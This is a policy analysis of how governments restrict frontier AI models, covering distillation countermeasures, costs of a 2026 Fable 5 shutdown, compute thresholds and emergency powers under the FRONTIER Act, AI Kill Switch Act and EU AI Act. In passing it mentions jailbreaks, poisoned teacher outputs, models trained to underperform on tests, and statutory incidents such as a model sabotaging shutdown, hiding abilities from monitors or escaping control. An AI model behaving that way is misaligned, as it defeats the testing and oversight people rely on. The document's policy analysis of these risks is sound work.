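Distillation shows that an ability may spread, but not that it is dangerous. A model that was excellent at drafting contracts but useless at hacking could attract the same kind of distillation campaign. Evidence of danger has to come from elsewhere, such as a cyber test. If that evidence exists, distillation makes the problem worse, because the copy may have the ability without the safeguards. That is a good reason to consider distillation when deciding how to protect a dangerous model, but not to treat it as a separate ground for withdrawing the model.

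Withdrawing a model is also a poor way to stop copying. The June order covered Mythos 5, on which Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts, but not Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which Alibaba's campaign targeted. A copier keeps the answers it has already saved and can switch to another model. To prevent that switch, the government would have to withdraw every strong American model, and some customers would then turn to open-weight substitutes, possibly including the suspected copies.

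| Remedy | How a copier might get round it | Cost to ordinary customers |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Open new accounts | Low, unless the developer bans the wrong ones |
| Rate limits | Spread requests over more accounts | High for large businesses |
| Identity checks | Use stolen credentials or buy saved answers | Delay and loss of privacy |
| Hidden or altered reasoning | Find prompts that reveal it | Less insight into answers, and possibly worse ones |
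| Sanctions on the copier | Work through front companies | Low for customers outside the sanctioned firm |
| Withdrawal | Switch to another model | Everyone loses access |

Some narrower remedies have at least partly worked. When Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber skills, the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic saw Zhipu's staff give up and switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Bans do less on their own. After Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

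Developers can also make answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, although *The Distillation Game* found that student models still learned something from summaries. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) tuned teacher models so that students trained on their answers learned badly. The joint advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers. An honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a banned customer could appeal.

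Sanctions penalize the copier, but they require evidence that others can check. By late July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved without objection the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of distillation attackers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) cites critics who objected that the bill relies too much on breaches of a company's terms of service, which vary and can change at any time. They proposed requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, with a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. The airline would not meet that test however many messages it sent, and investigators could apply the test without measuring how much the copy's abilities improved.

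## What do unclear thresholds cost developers and customers?

The US government has not published a cut-off for any of the five kinds of evidence. Developers therefore have to decide when to release a model, and customers whether to rely on it, without knowing what would lead the government to restrict it. This uncertainty could cost both groups money, but there is little data on how much it has cost them so far.

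### Planning a release

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26 that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He thought even the administration did not know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. If he was right, developers could not have learned the requirements by asking.

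A delay is expensive even if no customer leaves. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic has committed to huge payments for computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. The company must keep paying for the computers whether or not it can sell the model that runs on them.

At the end of June, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government's actions had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). That was a reasonable description of that week, but within two weeks both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale, and Anthropic released Opus 5 later in July. The known delays lasted weeks, but companies don't usually announce release dates that they considered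 and dropped, so any longer delays may not be public.

Briefing officials early did not protect either company from government intervention. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for officials and still had to limit its launch. Anthropic also gave officials a preview of its model before release, according to HSF Kramer (2026), but customers lost access to it three days after launch. OpenAI's customers did not lose a product they were already using, which gives developers a reason to prefer that officials raise any objection before launch.

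Uncertainty can also discourage companies from talking to officials. PYMNTS, summarising Politico's reporting, wrote that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. One adviser to frontier developers said they seemed to be "walking on eggshells". This account is anonymous and second-hand, but the incentive is plausible. A developer that expects a question to lead to a restriction may delay asking it or not ask at all, and the government would then learn less about new models.

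A developer must also guess how strict to make its safeguards. Since an order can take the whole product off sale, while false alarms annoy only some users, it is safer to block too much than too little. Anthropic's new classifier in June fits this pattern. However, the company allowed more security work on Fable 5.1 in September, so it did not become steadily more cautious.

Promises to customers are even harder to make. HSF Kramer noticed that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, require new access controls and limit where it deploys models. A developer that takes these risks seriously might prefer customers whom officials are likely to approve.

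Large developers may cope with unclear thresholds better than small ones. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that giving the US government early access to models can become a commercial advantage, because it brings a developer closer to lucrative security contracts. It also warns that without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone. A small developer with no staff in Washington would start those negotiations in a weak position.

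### What the shutdown cost Anthropic

In its prospectus, Anthropic lists the June controls among several government actions that could hurt its business. It warns that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

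Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that customers may delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) connects that warning to the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began months before the June order. These warnings are weak evidence that customers have left, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list fills about 94 of roughly 300 pages.

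*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026), in the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's growth slowed in June, largely because of the limits on Fable 5, and then recovered. Annualised revenue, which is a month's sales projected over a full year, rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, a 38% increase over two months that included the shutdown.

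Growth slowed again in the third quarter, when revenue reached $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The shutdown can't have caused this directly, because Fable 5 came back on the first day of that quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests other reasons, including unpopular Claude models, strong competition from Astra and problems with Fable's data-retention terms.

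Government policy is partly responsible for the data-retention problem. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told the Financial Times that the administration's retention rules had held back Fable's adoption. But customers who dislike a known rule would still dislike it if the government published its thresholds, so this effect doesn't come from uncertainty about the thresholds.

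After the order, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares for sale by May 21, 2027, from about 88% to 78%. It thought regulators would want to examine the risk that the government could switch off the company's main product. Anthropic still published its prospectus in October.

### What customers lost

Customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, from June 12 to July 1. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the order, made the most specific public complaint. It told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Legion had an obvious reason to emphasise the damage, and the case ended before a judge could test the claim. Other evidence of harm to individual customers is anecdotal.

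The damage was probably smaller than it could have been, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and few customers could have built important systems around it. Anthropic kept all its other models running. Even in July, after Fable 5 had returned, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's data, compared with about 11% for Fable 5 (Willison, 2026). A sudden order against a model that businesses had used for a year might do far more harm.

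Customers have to test a fallback model before relying on it, because it may respond differently to the same instructions. A fallback from the same developer is also useless if the government restricts all of that developer's models. A second supplier would help, but at least one set of payment records shows no sign that the shutdown led customers to keep using two suppliers.

Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) covers card payments by software companies and startups that were regular customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. The share that paid both companies fell from 26.8% in June to 15.4% in July. Some customers may have bought from OpenAI during the shutdown and stopped when it ended. Card records leave out companies that pay for a second model another way, such as through a cloud provider's invoice.

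HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their suppliers' contracts and make contingency plans. A contract could give customers a refund, early warning or access to a replacement, but the supplier would still have to obey an export order. RUSI reports that Microsoft went further in 2025, promising European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services. Customers could still lose access while the court considered the case.

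Some customers may also have to enforce the restriction themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls based on AI users' nationality. Without such controls, a multinational could buy access legally in Texas and give it to an engineer who isn't allowed to have it.

### Why the average downtime is misleading

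Suppose a customer has a 5% chance each quarter of losing access to a model for 19 days. The expected downtime is 4 × 0.05 × 19 = 3.8 days a year, or about 1% of the time. The 5% is illustrative, because nobody can estimate the real figure from one shutdown, especially without knowing what would cause another.

The 3.8 days of downtime is an average that no customer would experience. If the quarters are independent, a customer has an 81% chance of no outage in a year and a 19% chance of at least one 19-day outage. A service that failed for 15 minutes every day would have the same average.

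A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes could cope with the 15-minute failures, because doctors could wait or read the full notes. During a 19-day outage, it might have to bring in extra staff or postpone appointments.

For a bank, the amount of notice before an outage could matter as much as the outage's length. A bank that uses a model to review suspicious payments might need 14 days to test and approve a replacement. If the model becomes unavailable for 19 days without warning, the bank has no approved model for the first 14. With two weeks' notice, it could have the replacement ready on the first day. The original model's expected downtime is 3.8 days a year in both cases.

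Customers had almost no time to prepare for the June outage. Rasser argues that a scheduled 30-day government review before release would be better because it is "a known, priceable cost". The review would last longer than the outage, but customers would not yet depend on the model. It would still delay useful work, including that of security teams who could use the model to find and repair flaws.

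### Foreign buyers

The June order gave foreign customers particular reason to worry because it was aimed at them. At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed the need for "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). But they also knew they could not rely only on their own models and ignore the world's best.

The US government had been trying to persuade foreign partners to buy American AI. A programme created in July 2025 offers them packages of American AI equipment and models, with faster export licensing for the sellers. Ball told Axios that suddenly cutting off all foreign use of the best models showed that officials no longer cared about that strategy. This is one critic's view, and Axios did not report that any country had left the programme.

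RUSI describes European plans for home-grown AI tools and a British industry group, whose members include BAE Systems, that intends to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The June order is unlikely to have caused these commitments, because a legislative package or a coalition of defence companies takes months to arrange, but it may have made them easier to justify.

Rasser, who wants a permanent US review agency, thinks allies are already hedging because they find American export decisions unpredictable. He argues that a trusted American security review could become a selling point, as FedRAMP, the US government's standard security approval for cloud services, did with federal agencies. That is plausible if the review's findings are published, because a secret assessment would give foreign buyers little to rely on.

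### Do buyers switch to Chinese or open models?

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that unclear thresholds hurt developers and customers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the export control order and advertised borderless access. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open-weight models to customers who wanted control over their AI.

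Graylin and Rosenwasser call the three launches responses to American policy. The advertising may have been, but models take a long time to train, so Z.ai and Rio must have started work long before the order. These examples are good evidence that sellers saw an opportunity, but they don't show how many buyers changed supplier.

The main usage figures come from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But AIGazine had already reported a 61% share in April, two months before the shutdown. Fortune (2026) found that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order, when customers had hardly had time to react.

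Later figures don't show a clear jump either. In July, Forkast put Chinese models at 46.4% of OpenRouter's traffic and American ones at 35.7%. These shares can't safely be compared with the 61%, which covered only top models. Forkast says the controls encouraged customers to switch, but it doesn't separate the effect of the controls from the effect of lower prices. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese models began growing rapidly in March, alongside cheaper tokens.

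Spending by American businesses is stronger evidence against a large switch. *Cracks in the AI Thesis* and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), both from Ramp, track companies that use Ramp's payment services. The table combines their data with Slash's card data. Ramp's June figures are calculated from the monthly changes it reported.

| Measure | Source | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
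| Businesses paying Anthropic | Ramp | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% |
| Businesses paying OpenAI | Ramp | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% |
| AI-using businesses on platforms that offer open models | Ramp | 5.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Anthropic's share of spending on AI platforms | Slash | 47.6% | 67.9% | Not reported |

Anthropic gained customers in the month after the shutdown. Use of platforms that offer open models grew slowly and remained low, and some businesses on those platforms use them for closed models. Ramp also reports that first-time buyers still chose American companies. Slash's figures are volatile because a few large bills can change them, but its index of total AI spending implies that spending on Anthropic roughly tripled from June to July.

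Price seems to affect customers' choice of model more than politics does. In its first month back, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about half as much, made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI, although the government had delayed its release too. The Financial Times also reported that analysts and investors considered political uncertainty less important to customers than price and performance. The comparison isn't perfect, since the government never withdrew Sol after its public launch.

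However, data from Ramp and Slash can't settle the argument about foreign buyers. Ramp's adoption figures cover American businesses, which have less reason to fear a ban on foreign users. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers may also make no payment that Ramp or Slash would identify as AI spending.

Buyers in regulated industries also have reasons to avoid Chinese services. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), worries about where data goes already limit their use in the West, although running an open model in-house removes much of that problem. An American bank might therefore run a Chinese open model on its own servers but refuse to send data to its developer.

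On this evidence, cheap Chinese and open models were gaining users before June, and the shutdown did not visibly drive large numbers of US customers away from Anthropic. Fear of losing access may have influenced some foreign buyers, but the public evidence consists of statements, advertisements and individual projects, none of which measures how many buyers changed supplier for this reason.

### The case for official discretion

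Officials can reasonably object that companies would know exactly how far they may go if a threshold were published. If the limit is 50% on a cyber test, a developer might aim for 49%. That is the intended result when the test is a good measure of danger. It is a problem when the developer gets below the limit without making the model safer, for example by testing the model without a tool that customers can add later, or by training it to underperform on the test.

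Secret questions make it harder to tune a model to the test, but a secret threshold adds little protection, because a developer that wants to cheat will try to score as low as it can wherever the threshold is. Companies that have had several models assessed could also work out roughly where it is, while a new competitor could not. For example, if officials told a developer that its models scoring 42% and 55% were not covered but one scoring 61% was, the developer would know that the threshold was above 55% and no higher than 61%.

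A secret test is therefore easier to justify than a secret rule. Tax authorities publish tax rates without revealing exactly how they choose which returns to audit. Taxpayers can't tailor their returns to the audit formula, but they can find out what they owe and challenge a mistake. If the rates were also secret, even an honest taxpayer couldn't tell whether a bill was right.

A better argument for discretion is that a list of known dangers will eventually miss something, as a test of software exploits would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. Officials need some power to respond to dangers they did not foresee. But they could publish who may use that power, what evidence it requires and how long an order can last without predicting the danger. They could also publish thresholds for the dangers they already know how to measure.

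A long checklist would also be too slow in an emergency. If criminals were using a jailbroken model to attack hospitals, a government could not wait weeks for perfect evidence. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written decision within 30 days. The reviewers would check one specific claim against earlier tests of the model, so they would not have to test the whole model from scratch.

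Three days could still be too long during an attack. The rule could let officials restrict access first and review the evidence immediately afterwards. Their order would end automatically if they missed the review deadline. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the rule, since Rasser says CAISI has only about 30 people. Publishing the procedure in advance would not slow officials down, and in June an agreed procedure might have shortened the talks with Anthropic before the order.

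Uncertainty might also make developers more careful than a clear limit would. A company that doesn't know where the limit is may stay well below it for fear of crossing it, and Anthropic promised more testing and cooperation after the June order. But the same fear reportedly made companies reluctant to ask the White House questions. Officials who rely on uncertainty could get stricter safeguards but hear about fewer problems.

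## How do laws and bills define which models are covered and when one may be stopped?

A statute could reduce this uncertainty by letting developers know in advance which models officials may restrict and what officials must show before doing so. A law can cover a model without giving officials the power to restrict it. California's SB 53, for example, covers the most powerful models and requires large developers to publish safety policies, but it gives no official the power to take a model off the market.

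Most laws and bills set numerical thresholds for coverage, based on the computing power used to train a model and often on the money its developer earns or spends. Rules for stopping a model rely more on words such as "imminent", which leave more to an official's judgement.

### Which models are covered

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws and bills usually set the cut-off at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If 10,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

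Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. The measure also doesn't depend on the testers' skill, and a model can't lower it by underperforming on tests.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or reach are equivalent, based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of business users.

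SB 53 sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as does the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte. Both count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, bases its threshold on the cost of the computing power instead.

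| Law or bill | Compute line | Size of company | Who can move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | No minimum | The Commission, up or down |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Extra duties above $50 million in revenue and from $1 billion in AI spending over three years; more above $5 billion and from $10 billion | A new Commerce under secretary, but only up |
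| AI Kill Switch Act | Computing power worth over $100 million | At least $500 million in revenue from such AI in the previous year | The homeland security secretary, every year |

Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a risk policy and pay for a yearly audit, and the very largest must hire a licensed outside body to assess whether their protections are adequate. A developer of any size could receive an emergency order to stop a model.

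The Kill Switch Act covers only companies that already sell a lot of AI. A well-funded laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally for a year without being covered, because the model would earn no revenue.

### How well does compute measure ability?

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included models that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed this to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used "considerably less".

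Those models, which Anthropic did not name, are not frontier models under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, however well they perform. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more than 10²⁶ operations.

A fixed compute line covers less each year because developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take:

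- 10²⁶ ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵, after one year;
- 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years.

After two years, a new model with that ability would be below even the EU's threshold. This calculation holds the ability constant, but leading developers also build more capable models. If they increased compute fast enough, their newest models would stay above 10²⁶, and only imitations trained with less compute would fall below it. According to Anthropic's figures, some of its leading models were below 10²⁶ when they were new, so this isn't happening reliably.

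Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold alone could miss capable models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company called that threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, but at a sixfold annual rate of progress, moving from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets only about 15 months of it.

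According to the same article, McCandlish said that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, the threshold did not cover one of the year's most serious AI incidents. However, he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't have other developers' training data, and the article doesn't explain how he knew what OpenAI's models had used.

David Sacks, by contrast, warned that a cut-off of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help richer rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed cut-off. That estimate may be right for some models, but it poorly describes most of Anthropic's.

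Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Suppose a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second rents for $3.40 an hour. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $24 million, which many startups could afford, and one of 10²⁶ would cost about $240 million. Setting a minimum company size would protect those startups, but it would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model.

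At the same prices, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million would buy about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so that bill would cover some models that the FRONTIER Act misses. If chip rental prices halved, the equivalent compute threshold would rise to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, even as better algorithms made smaller training runs more dangerous. The homeland security secretary could correct this in the yearly update.

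The FRONTIER Act does not allow a similar correction. Its under secretary must review the threshold at least every two years, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, but may only raise it. This restriction is hard to justify if the aim is to cover the models that pose catastrophic risks. An official who found that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could cause a disaster would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it.

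OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers base their self-imposed limits partly on pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, but a law based on loss would have treated them alike because, according to Radar Digital, their losses were nearly the same.

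### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm has to be large: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
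- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance was large enough, but people planned it. To link a similar theft to a model, officials would probably have to show that the model had helped develop a cyber weapon.

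The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster could be years away. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a secretary who wanted to act could rely on the definition.

An order would start as provisional, based on a "preliminary determination". The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent for them. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order expires after 45 days at most.

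To keep the restriction in place, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Every order, including a provisional one, must describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction. If the developer meets those conditions, the secretary must lift the restriction.

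At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This protection is fairly weak because the bill doesn't define "adequate" and the secretary can choose the hearing officer. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a constitutional claim. A federal court in Washington, D.C., can then overturn the final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

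The bill states how much harm justifies an order but doesn't specify a test for predicting that harm. If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, the secretary must apply them before making a final finding. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to publish any methods, and it allows a provisional order without a technical assessment. Two secretaries could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak report.

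Section 8 would also be the government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an action that bypassed it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says this rule binds "any federal actor", and the bill names the president.

### Shutdown orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. It would also make covered companies maintain a working way to cut off users or shut down a model, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require.

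The secretary could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- it escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

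Three of these require no deaths or financial loss. The Kill Switch Act would therefore allow an order after much less harm than the FRONTIER Act requires, but never before an incident. If testers discovered that a model could disable a power grid, the secretary could not stop it until an incident occurred.

The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This makes sense when a model misbehaves inside a sealed test, since the test is meant to find such behaviour. However, it could also exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, which began during an OpenAI benchmark run. The government could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's servers. The bill doesn't settle this, although its sponsors cite the intrusion as a reason to pass it.

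An order has no time limit, and the bill contains no procedure for ending one. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. This gives it quicker access to a judge than the FRONTIER Act does, but the bill doesn't specify how much evidence the government needs.

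### The European power

The Commission has a broader power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Under the Act's timetable, this power began on August 2, 2026, so the Commission could not have used it during the June dispute.

The EU AI Act does not set a number of deaths or an amount of damage that triggers a recall. The Commission can require safety measures only if its own evaluation of the model raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may hold talks with the provider first and accept binding commitments instead.

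| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | European Commission |
| What they must show | Present or impending risk of a catastrophe | An incident that has already happened | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
| What they can stop | Development, release or internal use, for all users or some | Use of the model, from one account to a full shutdown | Availability on the EU market |
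| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No limit stated | No limit stated |
| Burden of proof | On the government at the hearing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Court review | After a final order | Petition within 60 days | EU courts |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
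| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days | "Without undue delay" |

SB 53 also has a 15-day reporting deadline, cut to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The American fines are small relative to the largest companies' revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was about $185 million a day, so a $10 million daily fine would take about 5% of a day's revenue and a $20 million fine about 11%. A company could in theory pay the fine and keep selling. The threat of prison under the FRONTIER Act, or of a court injunction under either bill, would probably deter executives more.

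Neither American bill could recall weights that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to the developer's modified versions of the model and, by default, to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not affect a foreign rival that had distilled the model on its own.

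### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it risked causing more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds.

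Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in when a judge gets involved. The Next Web reported that under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government acts first, and the developer may wait more than six weeks for a judge. Anthropic's version would protect better against a mistaken or politically motivated order, but it would work less well in a fast-moving attack unless judges could rule within hours.

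The draft would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic later admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

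Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put existing ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft's terms were poor even as a compromise, and that offering them as a starting point was a bad sign.

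Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for further legislation in November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles for it: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The last two concern how fast AI develops across many models, which a compute threshold for a single model cannot measure.

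### Would either bill have allowed the June order?

On the public facts, the AI Kill Switch Act would not have allowed the homeland security secretary to intervene against Fable 5, because there was no covered incident to cite. Researchers had got past the model's safeguards, but nobody has reported that it resisted a shutdown, hid its actions, escaped control or caused $100 million in damage.

The bill's text is narrower than its sponsors' description of it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June and that the bill addresses that episode and future cases of "insufficient guardrails", but the bill does not count a weak safeguard as a covered incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would let the government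 act on a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk when it describes the controls that companies might have to build, but not as grounds for an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to applying. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have to exceed 10²⁶ operations, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Even if they did, the commerce secretary would need a preliminary determination that Fable 5 posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

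The known findings in the Amazon report only weakly support that. Some of the flaws were in public catalogues, and the bill excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. Anthropic's argument that other models could produce the same results would help it less, because that exclusion requires a source "other than a foundation model". But the company could also argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available", and so doesn't count as weapons assistance. The bill needs clearer wording on this point, since the dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether other models could produce the same results.

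Lutnick could instead have argued that the jailbreak might expose much stronger abilities than the researchers had tested. The bill requires no test and states no level of evidence for a preliminary determination, so that argument might have been enough for a provisional order. Including Mythos 5 would have been harder to justify, because its approved partners didn't need a jailbreak. The bill allows restrictions on "categories of persons", so Lutnick could still have limited an order to foreign nationals.

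Anthropic would have received more information than it did in June. The order would have had to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. At the hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information Lutnick had relied on.

However, Anthropic might not have got its models back any sooner than June 30, when the actual controls ended. If Commerce had served a provisional order on June 12 and Anthropic had requested a hearing on the last permitted day, Lutnick could have taken until July 22 to decide. The provisional order could have lasted until July 27 without a final order or ordinary court review.

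The government might also have avoided Section 8, since that section is the exclusive route only when officials act in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so Commerce could have argued that it was using export law for a different purpose. Anthropic could have responded by citing officials' public statements about the jailbreak, and a court would have had to decide which reason mattered.

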